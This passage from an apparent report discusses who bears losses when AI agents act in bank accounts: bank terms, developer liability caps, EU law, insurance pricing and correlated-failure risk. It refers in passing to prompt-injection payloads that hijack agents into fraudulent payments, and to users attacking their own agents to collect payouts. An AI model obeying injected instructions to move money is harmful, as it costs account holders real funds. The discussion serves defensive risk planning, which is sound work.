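In the autumn of 2026, large US banks began to put these losses on their customers. JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the losses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). Citi's new terms treat everything an outside agent does in an account as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent (송, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, 2026). Wells Fargo followed on November 24 (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026).

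PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes a common position among the banks, which let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own. Citi allows only limited, read-only access through certain data-sharing providers. Bank of America is restricting agents while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) adds that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits to better-paying products. The banks therefore have a commercial reason as well as a security reason to keep agents out.

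It is unclear whether courts will enforce the new terms. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents' transactions to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits. Until courts decide, a customer should plan on bearing the loss.

Claims against the agent's developer may not recover much either. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from mid-2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the building firm paid $200 a month under such terms, it could claim at most $2,400 of a $200,000 loss. It might also need the developer's logs to prove the claim.

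European law will treat injuries differently from lost money. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt Directive 2024/2853, which treats software as a product. According to ActuIA, a company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand will be liable without fault when a defect injures someone or destroys their non-professional data, and no contract clause can remove the victim's right to claim. The directive does not cover lost money. An injured hospital patient could have a claim, but the building firm would have none under this law for a stolen payment or deleted business files. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over reviving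 the proposal.

### How liability changes what a deployer will buy

The building firm's $5,000 payee list pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $200,000 loss by more than 2.5 percentage points. If somebody else would pay 90 percent of the loss, the list would have to lower that chance by more than 25 points, so the firm has much less reason to prevent the same total harm.

The problem is worse for the personal agent, because users bear losses that only the developer can do much to prevent. In the example with 100,000 exposures, 100 people lose a total of $20,000. If the banks' terms and the developer's contract both hold, the developer loses only some goodwill. Moving liability to users may make them choose agents more carefully, but they can't repair a weakness in an agent's model.

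*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes making whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk responsible for it. The agent's provider would answer for actions outside the agent's authorised scope and for missing logs, and a platform such as a bank would answer for negligent login security. This division makes each party responsible for the controls it can install, and it would give the personal agent's developer a direct financial reason to enforce the $5 limit, though the paper's economic model doesn't prove that the division is the best one.

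### What insurance can and cannot do

Insurance can make an occasional large loss bearable. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) say an insured agent should be deployed only if its expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. If an agent saved the building firm an assumed $15,000 a year, and the firm paid $4,000 for the premium and $5,000 for the payee list and expected $3,000 in uninsured losses, it would come out $3,000 ahead.

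Insurance pays for harm but doesn't prevent it, and fully insured customers may take less care, a problem called moral hazard. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance alone creates this risk unless liability depends on verified limits on what the agent can do. Pricing can reduce this risk or add to it. In a simulated portfolio, Xu and colleagues found that charging every customer of a product the same premium made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial deployments received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. Under flat pricing, a treasury department that installs a strict cap gets no discount for it.

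Xu and colleagues argue that insurers can price an agent only if it has a defined role with bounded permissions, because the records of an agent that may do anything aren't comparable with one another. An insurer that accepts this will demand much the same limits a cautious deployer would choose. In the paper's test on 1,000 real records of coding agents, intervening when a record showed enough risk cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent. This suggests that such demands are worthwhile, although the losses were estimates and not actual claims.

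Many companies may already have some insurance cover for their agents without knowing it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most agent risk falls under existing cyber and liability policies that neither mention nor price it. Insurers have begun to add exclusions. Trout works for a company that specialises in insuring AI, so he has an interest in describing the market as unprepared. A deployer can check the claim by asking its insurer in writing whether a payment made by a hijacked agent is covered.

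Shared weaknesses are especially hard to insure. An insurer normally relies on its customers having bad years at different times. If one flaw can hit all of them together, the variance of the average loss per customer never falls below about

*q*(1 − *q*)(S − L)²

however many customers the insurer has. Here *q* is the yearly chance of a shared failure, S is the average loss per customer in a year with one, and L is the average loss in an ordinary year. Assume that *q* is 1 percent, S is $200 and L is $1. The average loss is then about $3 per customer per year, or $30 million for 10 million customers. In a year with a shared failure, the insurer owes $2 billion.

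Trout and colleagues say that three model providers account for over 80 percent of deployments. They recommend that insurers exclude risks they can't yet insure, such as losses from a failure at a model provider. If insurers take that advice, a deployer's policy could cover an isolated mistake but not a flaw that hits every customer of the same product, which is the case where the deployer most needs a guarantee.

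Hua and colleagues propose that developers back specific promises with money, such as a promise that an agent will never exceed a payment cap. After a complaint, an independent verifier would check the agent's records, and the user would receive a fixed sum if the agent had broken the promise. In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained one, or 79.8 percent when the agent software kept better-structured records. It also wrongly flagged about 7 percent of cases.

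Such a promise compensates the user after the harm, so it can't replace a cap that stops the payment. The deposit may also run out. In one of the paper's examples it covers ten payouts, so if 100 users claimed after a shared failure, 90 would have to wait for the developer to add money. Users could even attack their own agents to collect the payout. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should keep its promises whatever the user writes. But a large payout can then make an attack profitable.

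### When to decide again

New permissions are the most important reason to review the decision, and the deployer always knows about them in advance. The Frontier Model Forum says the possible damage grows directly with the permissions a user has granted. It suggests granting a permission only for the task that needs it and revoking it afterwards, but notes that this works poorly for recurring jobs. The building firm's daily invoices are one such job. If the shop's support agent is given permission to send refunds to any card, a fraudster no longer needs a card that has paid for something, and the assumed $5 cost per attempt is immediately out of date.

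Growth in the number of users is easier to miss. With the $5 limit, the assumed payload becomes profitable once it can reach a million users. A developer can calculate this threshold for its own product and set an alert well below it. A business customer has less access to user figures and may have to rely on press reports.

The treasury company should also recalculate when an attack gets cheaper, such as when a tester achieves the same result for much less money or a new open-weight model does noticeably better at this kind of work. It should test again whenever the vendor changes the model.

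The first verified theft from any user of the same agent deserves an immediate response, because it shows that a working payload exists and that somebody has got the money out. The thief has also already paid to develop the attack, so attacking the next victim may cost only as much as sending another email. Until the developer has fixed the weakness, the building firm could limit its agent to drafting payments.

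News of such an attack may arrive late. Since September 11, 2026, makers of digital products sold in the EU have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). But these deadlines begin only when the maker finds out, and a prompt injection that looks like ordinary invoice fraud may go unrecognised for months. A deployer can ask its vendor to promise direct notice, and should investigate any unexplained payment as a possible attack on the agent.

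A change in who bears the losses should also prompt a new decision, even if the attackers and the agent are the same. A Citi customer who relied on the bank to absorb a fraudulent transfer in October may have to bear the whole loss under the November terms, so a limit that wasn't worth the trouble before may now be worthwhile.
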